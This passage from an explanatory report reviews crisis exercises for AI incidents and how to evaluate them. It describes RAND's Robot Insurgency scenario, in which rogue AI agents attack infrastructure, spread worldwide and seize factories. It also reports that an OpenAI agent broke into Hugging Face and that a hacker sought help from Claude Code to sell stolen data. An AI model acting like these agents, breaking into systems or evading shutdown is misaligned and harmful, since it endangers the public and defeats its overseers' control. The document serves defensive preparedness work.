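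Software can record much of this. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 teams, mostly students, who handled several incidents at once in sessions of about 90 minutes. A free platform timestamped every email and action. Teams did about a fifth of the key tasks without any accompanying email. These were mostly simple steps, such as blocking a network address, and evaluators who read only the messages would miss them.

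Conflicting orders are harder to count because evaluators must judge what counts as a conflict. When three coders sorted the student teams' emails by the kind of thinking each email required, their agreement was only moderate to substantial (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect). Two evaluators should therefore count conflicts separately before comparing their results.

### From notes to fixes

Players discuss what went well and badly as soon as play ends, in a meeting called a hotwash. Controllers and evaluators then hold their own debrief. Evaluators use the logs to reconstruct who did what and when before asking why. This order is especially useful with several failures, because players in different rooms will remember the exercise differently.

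The after-action report compares the results with the objectives and lists what to change. Each change needs an owner, a date, and someone to track it until it is finished. "Improve coordination" is too vague to track. A better entry would be "By 1 March, the head of security gives the deputy engineer access to the model store. On 8 March, the deputy checks a stored model while the lead engineer is away." The check on 8 March tests whether the fix works.

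The National AI Centre suggests that teams leave an exercise with one to three actions they could realistically make progress on in the next few months. An exercise with three failures will probably produce more actions, but a company that lists 30 is unlikely to finish them before the next exercise.

### Comparing failures alone and together

A team that does badly in the combined exercise might handle each failure just as badly on its own. To find out whether the combination was the problem, researchers could have the same teams face the same failures both one at a time and together.

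Each team would need two versions of the scenario, because players would recognise a failure they had already seen. Version X could be the hospital, and version Y a bank whose AI wrongly blocks payments. With 12 teams, three would follow each plan:

| First day | Second day |
|---|---|
| X, one failure at a time | Y, all together |
| Y, one failure at a time | X, all together |
| X, all together | Y, one failure at a time |
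| Y, all together | X, one failure at a time |

This arrangement prevents practice or an easier version from favouring one side of the comparison. Within each group of three teams, each team's combined session would begin with a different failure. Covering all six orders of the failures in every group would take 24 teams.

The main result would be how each team's performance on a failure changes when other failures are under way. If a team takes 25 minutes to stop the cancellations when they are the only problem, and 40 minutes with two other failures under way, the overlap added 15 minutes. Comparing each team with itself matters because teams differ so much. In the study by Borchers and colleagues, stable differences between teams accounted for about a fifth of the variation in whether they completed tasks. Parenthoën and colleagues also found it hard to compare results across organisations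 with different staff and systems.

Some of the 15 minutes might come from having more to do. An extra session with one failure and many unrelated routine requests would help separate this effect from that of failures interfering with each other. If teams slow down just as much with routine requests, hiring another engineer may help more than improving coordination.

Twelve teams would be enough to detect only a large slowdown. If the slowdown varied between teams with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the estimated average would be uncertain by almost 10 minutes either way, so an average slowdown of 15 minutes would be clear but one of 5 minutes would not. With 24 teams, the uncertainty would fall to about 6 minutes either way.

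Few companies have 12 response teams, so an industry body or a university would probably have to organise the comparison. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), a partial precedent, proposes using timed injects in a tabletop exercise to compare three ways of analysing a manipulation campaign. A single company could still run both kinds of session with its own team, as long as it treated the result as a case study.

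### How these exercises go wrong

Overload is the most obvious danger. Parenthoën and colleagues warn that piling up injects can saturate people's attention. Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues (2026) warn in *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology*, the EU cybersecurity agency's guide, that too many can paralyse the response. The signs are unread messages, unanswered injects and a hotwash mostly about the pace. Some overload is realistic, so controllers shouldn't step in at the first missed message. But if two injects in a row get no response, they can hold the next one back. In the French exercises, when players were struggling with a problem, facilitators paused for up to 15 minutes to explain how to tackle it.

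When a scenario combines an implausible number of failures, players start joking, argue with the scenario or try to guess what the planners want. If every strange message signals another failure, they also learn to declare an incident each time, which makes their recognition times look better than they would be in real life. One or two alerts should therefore be harmless, and the briefing shouldn't reveal how many failures to expect. Parenthoën and colleagues recommend leaving out anything that serves no purpose in the exercise, but harmless alerts are useful because they test whether players can distinguish them from real failures.

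Exercises also go wrong when tasks take no time. If a player can say "the engineer checks the model" and it's done, the same engineer can work on two incidents at once, nobody asks for more staff, and every task succeeds. Planners can fix this by giving each player one card to place on a task for a set time. Checking the stored model might take 30 minutes, during which the engineer can't help anyone else.

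If senior staff are absent, players keep saying they would ask the chief executive and never make the ranking decision. A junior stand-in may hide this problem by approving everything. Zacharis and colleagues advise choosing players who have the authority to decide and the time to take part fully. An executive who can't spare four hours could agree to take calls between 1:10 and 3:00. If that is impossible, the exercise should go ahead under the company's written rules for delegating authority, since executives may be unreachable in a real crisis too.

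### Whether teams should master single failures first

There is a good case for starting with single failures. HSEEP recommends a series of increasingly complex exercises, each building on the one before. A team that doesn't know how to replace a stolen key will learn little from doing it during an outage, and evaluators won't be able to tell which problem made the team fail. Beginners may also learn too little to justify the expense. Parenthoën and colleagues concluded that an immersive exercise cost too much for teams that couldn't manage a crisis for seven hours. Zacharis and colleagues allow four to eight weeks to plan a tabletop exercise, and a functional exercise would probably take longer.

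Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. This suggests that exercises should rehearse ordinary misbehaviour before anything elaborate, although the sample predates today's agents and includes only publicly reported incidents.

But practice with single failures doesn't teach people to notice a second incident, share an engineer or rank three commanders' requests. A team that waits for complete mastery could also never run the exercise, because staff leave and labs replace their models within months. A reasonable entry requirement would be one completed drill for each playbook and a short-term containment plan for every system in the exercise. Brennen recommends such plans because finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and someone has to decide what the system does in the meantime.

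Before running an exercise with several failures, a team can practise parts of it in short drills. At the end of any single-failure drill, the facilitator can announce that the login service is down and give the team ten minutes to work out which steps would change. Future coordinators can also practise ranking three one-page incident reports in 20 minutes, which doesn't require knowing how to repair a model.

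## What exercises have shown

In the best-documented AI crisis exercises, government officials or industry experts spend a few hours discussing what they would do. These exercises test judgement more than speed, and they rarely include the engineers who would roll back a model or replace its keys. They are still useful evidence of how people behave when they don't yet know what has gone wrong. The electricity industry has run much larger exercises, in which cyber and physical attacks happen at the same time.

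### RAND's Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario called Robot Insurgency. RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise that needed no preparation. Players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

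In the first turn, players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was behind it. The second turn was set a week later. Players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents' motive was unknown.

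The week's delay was realistic. OpenAI took about as long to realise that its own agent had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

What players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome partner |
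| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, in cooperation with other countries | Necessary partner |

Players saw some of these options as mutually exclusive, since a government that had just mobilised against China could hardly ask for its help a few days later. The players therefore looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible, like the immediate steps a lab can take before it knows why its agents are attacking outsiders. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Isolation is less clearly the right step, because it can also cut off monitoring.

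A lab can face a smaller version of the same conflict. It should warn customers at once if its model is misbehaving, but if an intruder is responsible, a public warning may prompt the intruder to hide.

The players emphasized attribution partly because the scenario withheld the culprit's identity and invited them to discuss it. The wide differences between the responses they preferred are more informative.

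Some other findings came up in every run and some in only one or two:

| What players raised | Runs |
|---|---|
| Investment in rapid attribution of AI-enabled attacks | 4 of 4 |
| A way to shut down particular systems instead of all of them | 4 of 4 |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | 4 of 4 |
| A plan for talking to the public | 2 of 4 |
| Communications that a rogue agent couldn't compromise | 1 of 4 |

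Three out of four groups didn't raise the problem in the last row. A rogue agent that had spread as widely as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which would have made nearly every other response harder. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing a problem, a company that runs an exercise once will miss it 75% of the time. Running the same exercise with four different groups cuts that to about 32% (0.75⁴).

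The two groups that discussed public messaging disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some players thought the threat might justify destroying dangerous machines, while others replied that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Players also worried that hostile states would take advantage of the crisis, a threat the scenario didn't include, and asked for ways to deter them.

The scenario was one escalating crisis. In the first turn, players had to consider whether the cause was a deliberate attack or AI acting on its own, but only one of these explanations was true. Nobody had to handle two separate failures, divide a team between them or decide which should wait.

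There are other reasons for caution. Analysts at RAND or elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places in the four groups, and current and former government officials filled the other 17. Eleven of those 17 places were in the fourth run, so the first three runs had only six officials among 39 players. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The organisers also adjusted the scenario between runs, and RAND analysts drew the findings from their own observations and written notes instead of scoring what players did.

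Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control over AI because the potential harm is so large, so the exercise doesn't show how likely it is. They propose future runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly. Organisers could then see whether quick attribution changed any decisions, which would be more informative than asking players whether they want it.

### Two misused models in Europe

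*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging what it regarded as a strategic asset. This conflict of interest resembles a lab's reluctance to withdraw a profitable model.

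In the second turn, a competing open-weight model appeared, which anyone could download and run. It matched FlowGPT's capabilities and had few safeguards. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer but had no such leverage over the rival. Restricting FlowGPT might even have sent criminals to the rival model, which nobody could withdraw.

This is closer to a concurrent problem than Robot Insurgency was, because the second source of misuse arrived before players had dealt with the first. But both problems were misuse, and they started one after the other. The pairing is still practical, since overlapping misuse campaigns are what the fictional company should most expect.

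Players had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is probably the most useful finding for companies, since writing down a threshold takes very little effort.

A threshold applied to each incident separately can miss the combined effect of several. Suppose a lab calls in an Area Commander only when an incident affects at least 10,000 customers. Three incidents that each affect a different 4,000 customers would affect 12,000 in total, but none would reach the threshold. The lab could also call in an Area Commander when a set number of incidents are open, or when two incidents need the same person. It could use both triggers before anyone knows the cause.

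The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model without the developer's help, and no baseline showing which critical systems were exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't set priorities. International negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. The officials discussed whether to share threat intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. They found that giving the most exposed organisations specific, practical information was more useful than issuing a broad public warning or staying silent.

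These views come from experienced officials in three wealthy European countries, so they may not apply to governments with less technical help available. The sessions also used the same "Day After" method as Robot Insurgency.

### What the JCDC exercises changed

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) held two exercises in 2024 while preparing its AI playbook. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* describes the first, a four-hour tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 experts took part, from the US and other governments and from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. More than 90 attended the second, at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco.

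One aim listed in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* was to examine how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident". The phrase suggests one attack that develops over time, not several independent failures. The exercises also focused on sharing information between organisations, so a company couldn't use them to find out whether its own engineers would manage two incidents at once.

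The exercises led to some changes. A CISA official told Axios that the first exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies during an AI incident, and helped companies work out whom to contact in government. The second tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA says about 150 specialists from the two exercises helped shape the final version.

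It is unclear whether anyone shares more information as a result. In *Thoughts*, a commentary on the JCDC exercise, Lucas, an early supporter of the programme, calls the exercise valuable and well run but argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve. Members of a large group may be one another's suppliers, customers and competitors. Lucas suggests that companies may hold back because they think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, rather than because they lack channels, in which case a new playbook would do little to help.

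A better exercise for this purpose would give players something to lose. For example, one lab's player could have evidence of an intruder at a rival lab, but sharing it would reveal an embarrassing fact about the security of the player's own lab. Evaluators could then see what the player shares and how quickly.

Lucas also doubts that AI incidents are very different from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and expects existing response processes to adapt. Participants who spoke to Axios thought they needed a different playbook. Both could be right about different failures. A stolen key is much the same problem whether it gives access to a model store or a payroll database, but if a model cancels appointments without any attacker involved, the security team has no intruder to look for.

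### Exercises at AI companies and banks

In October 2026, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. They thought a cyberattack was the most likely cause, possibly one that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

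The planning included attempts to imagine worst cases, but it focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The companies wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after such an event. This is preparation for a political backlash and gives little evidence of whether the companies could contain the incident that caused it.

The labs may still be running operational exercises. OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI's scenarios contain, so they can't judge whether any of them combines failures.

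Incident response can include political planning, since executives will have to answer questions from Congress while engineers are still working. Both groups may need the same few people. If the head of safety spends the first afternoon briefing politicians, someone else will need the authority to pause a model. A lab could test this in an exercise by having a controller play a senator's office that demands a call within the hour.

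Curi also describes a campaign against South Korean financial firms that would make a good scenario. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a hacker used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Each lab would have seen only part of the crime. An exercise based on it could give the theft to one team and the attempted sale to another, and leave them to discover that the same hacker was behind both.

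The financial industry has run exercises on related failures, though the available examples are from 2024. The American Bankers Association's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VII After-Action Report* (2024) summarises an exercise organised by SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, that simulated the outage of a critical outside supplier. Many firms had experience with such a loss and procedures for handling it. This result is encouraging for provider outages, but the exercise simulated only one failure.

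FS-ISAC (2024), which financial firms use to share threat information, planned a half-day tabletop exercise in which an attacker used deepfakes and trading algorithms to undermine confidence in the financial sector. It was open to staff working on AI, liquidity and brand reputation. In this scenario, misuse of AI could set off a cascade in which false news leads customers to withdraw money and creates a real cash shortage, which correcting the story would not by itself fix.

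### Whether any exercise staged all four failures

None of these exercises combined model misbehaviour, misuse, infrastructure compromise and a provider outage:

| Exercise | Main failure | How events related in time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Model misbehaviour that compromised infrastructure | One escalating crisis |
| European sessions | Misuse of two models | Started in sequence, then overlapped |
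| JCDC | Cyber incident involving an AI system | One multistage incident, as far as the stated aims show |
| "Day after" planning | Most likely a cyberattack | One event and its political aftermath |
| FS-ISAC | Misuse | One campaign that could set off a cascade |
| Quantum Dawn VII | Outage of an outside supplier | Single failure |

The public record is a weak guide to what companies do in private. CISA didn't disclose the scenario for the first JCDC exercise at the time, and Axios called this standard practice for tabletop exercises. A lab would have even more reason to keep quiet about an exercise that exposed a weakness in its defences. Some lab may well have rehearsed all four failures together without disclosing it.

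Robot Insurgency comes closest to simulating several simultaneous AI failures, and organisers could extend it fairly easily. While players respond to the rogue agents, a cloud failure could cut off the AI tools they are using to analyse the attack, and criminals could use an unrelated model to impersonate emergency services. Players would then have to work out that the three problems had different causes, which the original scenario did not require.

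### GridEx and combined attacks on the electricity grid

North America's electricity industry has long rehearsed combined attacks in GridEx, an exercise held every two years by the information-sharing centre of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability.

The latest edition, GridEx VIII, took place in November 2025. APPA (2025), the trade association for publicly owned utilities, reports that more than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023. SecurityWeek attributes the growth partly to new ways of participating. The organisations responded simultaneously for two days, each using its own emergency plans, and a tabletop exercise followed on the third day.

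In the scenario, a hostile state launched a coordinated cyber and physical attack. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) adds that the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* describes the tabletop, in which drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station. This led to extensive load shedding, in which operators deliberately cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid stable.

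One of the main findings was that utilities could detect drones near their equipment but were unsure which detection technology the law allowed. They were also reluctant to interfere with a drone in flight, because US aviation rules treat it like any other aircraft. A NERC official told Utility Dive that utilities could act only once a drone was safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to clarify the rules and say what help they would provide.

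AI companies have a similar problem. Hugging Face could revoke the credentials that OpenAI's agents were using, but only OpenAI could shut the agents off. An exercise could give one team, playing the attacked company, the evidence and another team, playing the other lab, the ability to shut the agents off, then measure how long the call between them takes.

The previous edition, GridEx VII, was a clearer test of response and recovery. Over two days in November 2023, participants worked through how to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* reports that more than 15,000 people took part from about 250 organisations, including gas and telecommunications companies and both governments.

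Players needed ways to talk to each other when normal channels failed. According to APPA, NERC would follow up by strengthening its hotline for the control centres that coordinate the grid, and the information-sharing centre would consider keeping a directory of satellite phone numbers for industry leaders. The report also called for more discussion of how the government's priorities fit into utilities' existing plans for restoring power. This resembles the ranking problem at a lab, except that utilities already have restoration plans to start from.

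One adversary caused all of these failures, so they were concurrent but not independent. The exercise therefore tests workload, communication and the order of repairs better than it tests whether players can recognise an unrelated fault. A planner could test for that by adding an ordinary equipment failure in the middle of the attack and recording how long players blame the adversary for it.

GridEx's format, which spreads players across many sites, might suit AI even better than its scenarios do. Labs, cloud companies and deployers could each respond from their own offices, using their own playbooks and phone lists. If one player withdrew a model, others would lose service and have to find out why. This problem doesn't come up in a tabletop exercise held in one room, because everyone hears the announcement.

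Running such an exercise on the scale of GridEx would be difficult, however, because labs compete and their customers are spread across industries, while grid operators share a physical network and an organisation that coordinates their reliability. A first attempt with two labs, one cloud company and five deployers would be more realistic, and would still include a shared supplier and several customers who might need the same fallback.

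### Findings that recur

The strongest recurring finding is that responders might lose the communication channels they need to coordinate. Players reached this conclusion in GridEx VII and in one of the Robot Insurgency runs. The two exercises had different organisers, players and threats, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar AI exercises would be. It strengthens the case for giving AI responders a separate chat service or phone line.

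Governments' dependence on companies came up even more often. In Robot Insurgency, players noted that most AI expertise is in the private sector and that officials would need information from the owners of affected networks. The European officials had to rely on the developer's assessment of its own model. The first JCDC exercise helped each side find the right people to call. But contacts alone don't solve the problem Lucas raises, because a company can still decide not to share information.

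Players also repeatedly lacked a precise way to act. Those in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down specific systems but didn't know which were vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The utilities in GridEx VIII could see the drones but couldn't legally stop them in the air. This is another reason for a lab to have narrow shutdown controls and to agree on who is responsible for each one.

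Players in both sets of RAND exercises had trouble defining the crisis. They were uncertain about the attacker in one set and about the threshold in the other. This is weaker evidence than two unrelated organisations reaching the same conclusion, because the exercises share a method and both deliberately gave players incomplete information.

The method also tends to produce long lists of needs, because organisers ask experienced officials what capabilities they would like and nobody in the room has to pay for them. Smith and colleagues describe seven capabilities and five playbooks that players wanted, but the runs give no basis for deciding which to buy first. Giving players a fixed budget would be a simple improvement. If a group could afford only two of the seven capabilities, its choice would be better evidence of what it thought it lacked.

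### Whether exercises improve real responses

People usually like exercises, but that is weak evidence that the exercises work. After GridEx IV in 2017, NERC found that 42% of survey respondents thought the exercise had met their expectations very well and 55% thought it had met them well, 97% in total. In the same survey, 22% said it had not offered an effective opportunity to practise communicating with outside organisations such as the police and state emergency managers. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 19% (97 + 22 − 100) were satisfied with an exercise they thought had missed something important.

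Organisers' claims that an exercise helped need similar care. In RTO Insider's *NERC*, representatives of NERC and the federal government credit GridEx VI with helping the industry prepare for current threats. They are well placed to know what utilities changed, but they have an interest in the exercise's success. Their claim of better preparation also doesn't show that responses became faster or safer.

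Changes made after an exercise are stronger evidence of its value than participants' satisfaction. Participants in the GridEx VII executive tabletop met again in late March 2024 to agree on the recommendations. Manny Cancel, the head of NERC's information-sharing centre, told reporters that several participants had already started implementing some of them, according to Daily Energy Insider. The JCDC playbook is another product. But a company can publish a playbook or buy satellite phones and still respond badly if nobody uses them.

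Performance measured during an exercise is better evidence still. A company that repeats an exercise on a platform like the one the student teams used can see whether its team gets faster. But some of the improvement may come from familiarity with exercises, and a team may do much worse in an unexpected incident at 3 a.m. on a Sunday than in an exercise it knows is coming.

The most important outcome is performance in real incidents, which is difficult to attribute to exercises. Companies that run many exercises probably also have more staff, better tools and more interested executives, so the exercises may explain little of any faster recovery. A company may also start running exercises because it had a bad year, which would make exercises look harmful.

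Provider outages offer a fairer test because one outage hits many deployers at once. An industry group could recruit 40 deployers and randomly assign 20 to run the exercise in January and 20 in July. Between those dates, it could compare how long the two groups take to move critical work to a fallback during real outages. Companies in the July group would still get the exercise, so they would have less reason to refuse.

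If the companies' average switching times had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the estimated difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 13 minutes either way. The study could detect a 15-minute improvement but not a 5-minute one. Data from more outages would make each company's average more precise, but it wouldn't replace having more companies.

The same comparison could cover concurrent incidents. At the invented company's rates, about five incidents in six months would start while another was open, or roughly 100 across each group of 20. Smaller deployers would have far fewer. Incidents also vary much more than outages, so evaluators would need to compare similar pairs or focus on simple measures, such as whether anyone told the first commander about the second incident.

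Until someone does such a study, the case for using exercises as inspections is stronger than the case for using them as training. Training helps only if people remember it and apply it under pressure, perhaps a year later. But if an exercise reveals that the deputy engineer can't open the model store, the company can fix the permission that afternoon, and the fix is useful whether or not the exercise made anyone a better responder.
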